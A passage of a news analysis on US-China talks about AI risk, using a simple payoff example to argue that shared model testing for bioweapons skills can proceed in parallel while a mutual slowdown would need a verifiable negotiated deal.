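The better approach depends on the precaution. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that testing models for bioweapons skills has a downside of 3 and a benefit of 5 for the country that does it, whatever its rival does. Each government should then test, and an exchange of methods is enough. Now suppose that slowing the development of the most powerful models has a downside of 10 for the country that does it, including the lead it might lose, and makes each of the two countries safer by 6. A country that slows down alone is 4 worse off. If both slow down, each is 2 better off, but a country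 that keeps going while the other slows is 6 better off. Parallel action therefore won't produce restraint, which would require a negotiated deal and a way to detect cheating.

McGuire's approach is therefore the only one that could deliver a mutual slowdown, but it is also the one the two governments are least prepared for. They have no tested method of verification and have not published the same account of their last meeting. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that relations would allow. He also sees some value in talks that only help the two governments understand the risks and build confidence.

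Exchanging information could help the governments reach a deal, since they can't limit what they can't define or measure. It could also replace a deal if officials come to treat regular meetings as proof of progress. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The delegations that met in Geneva in May 2024 had a chance to begin that conversation.
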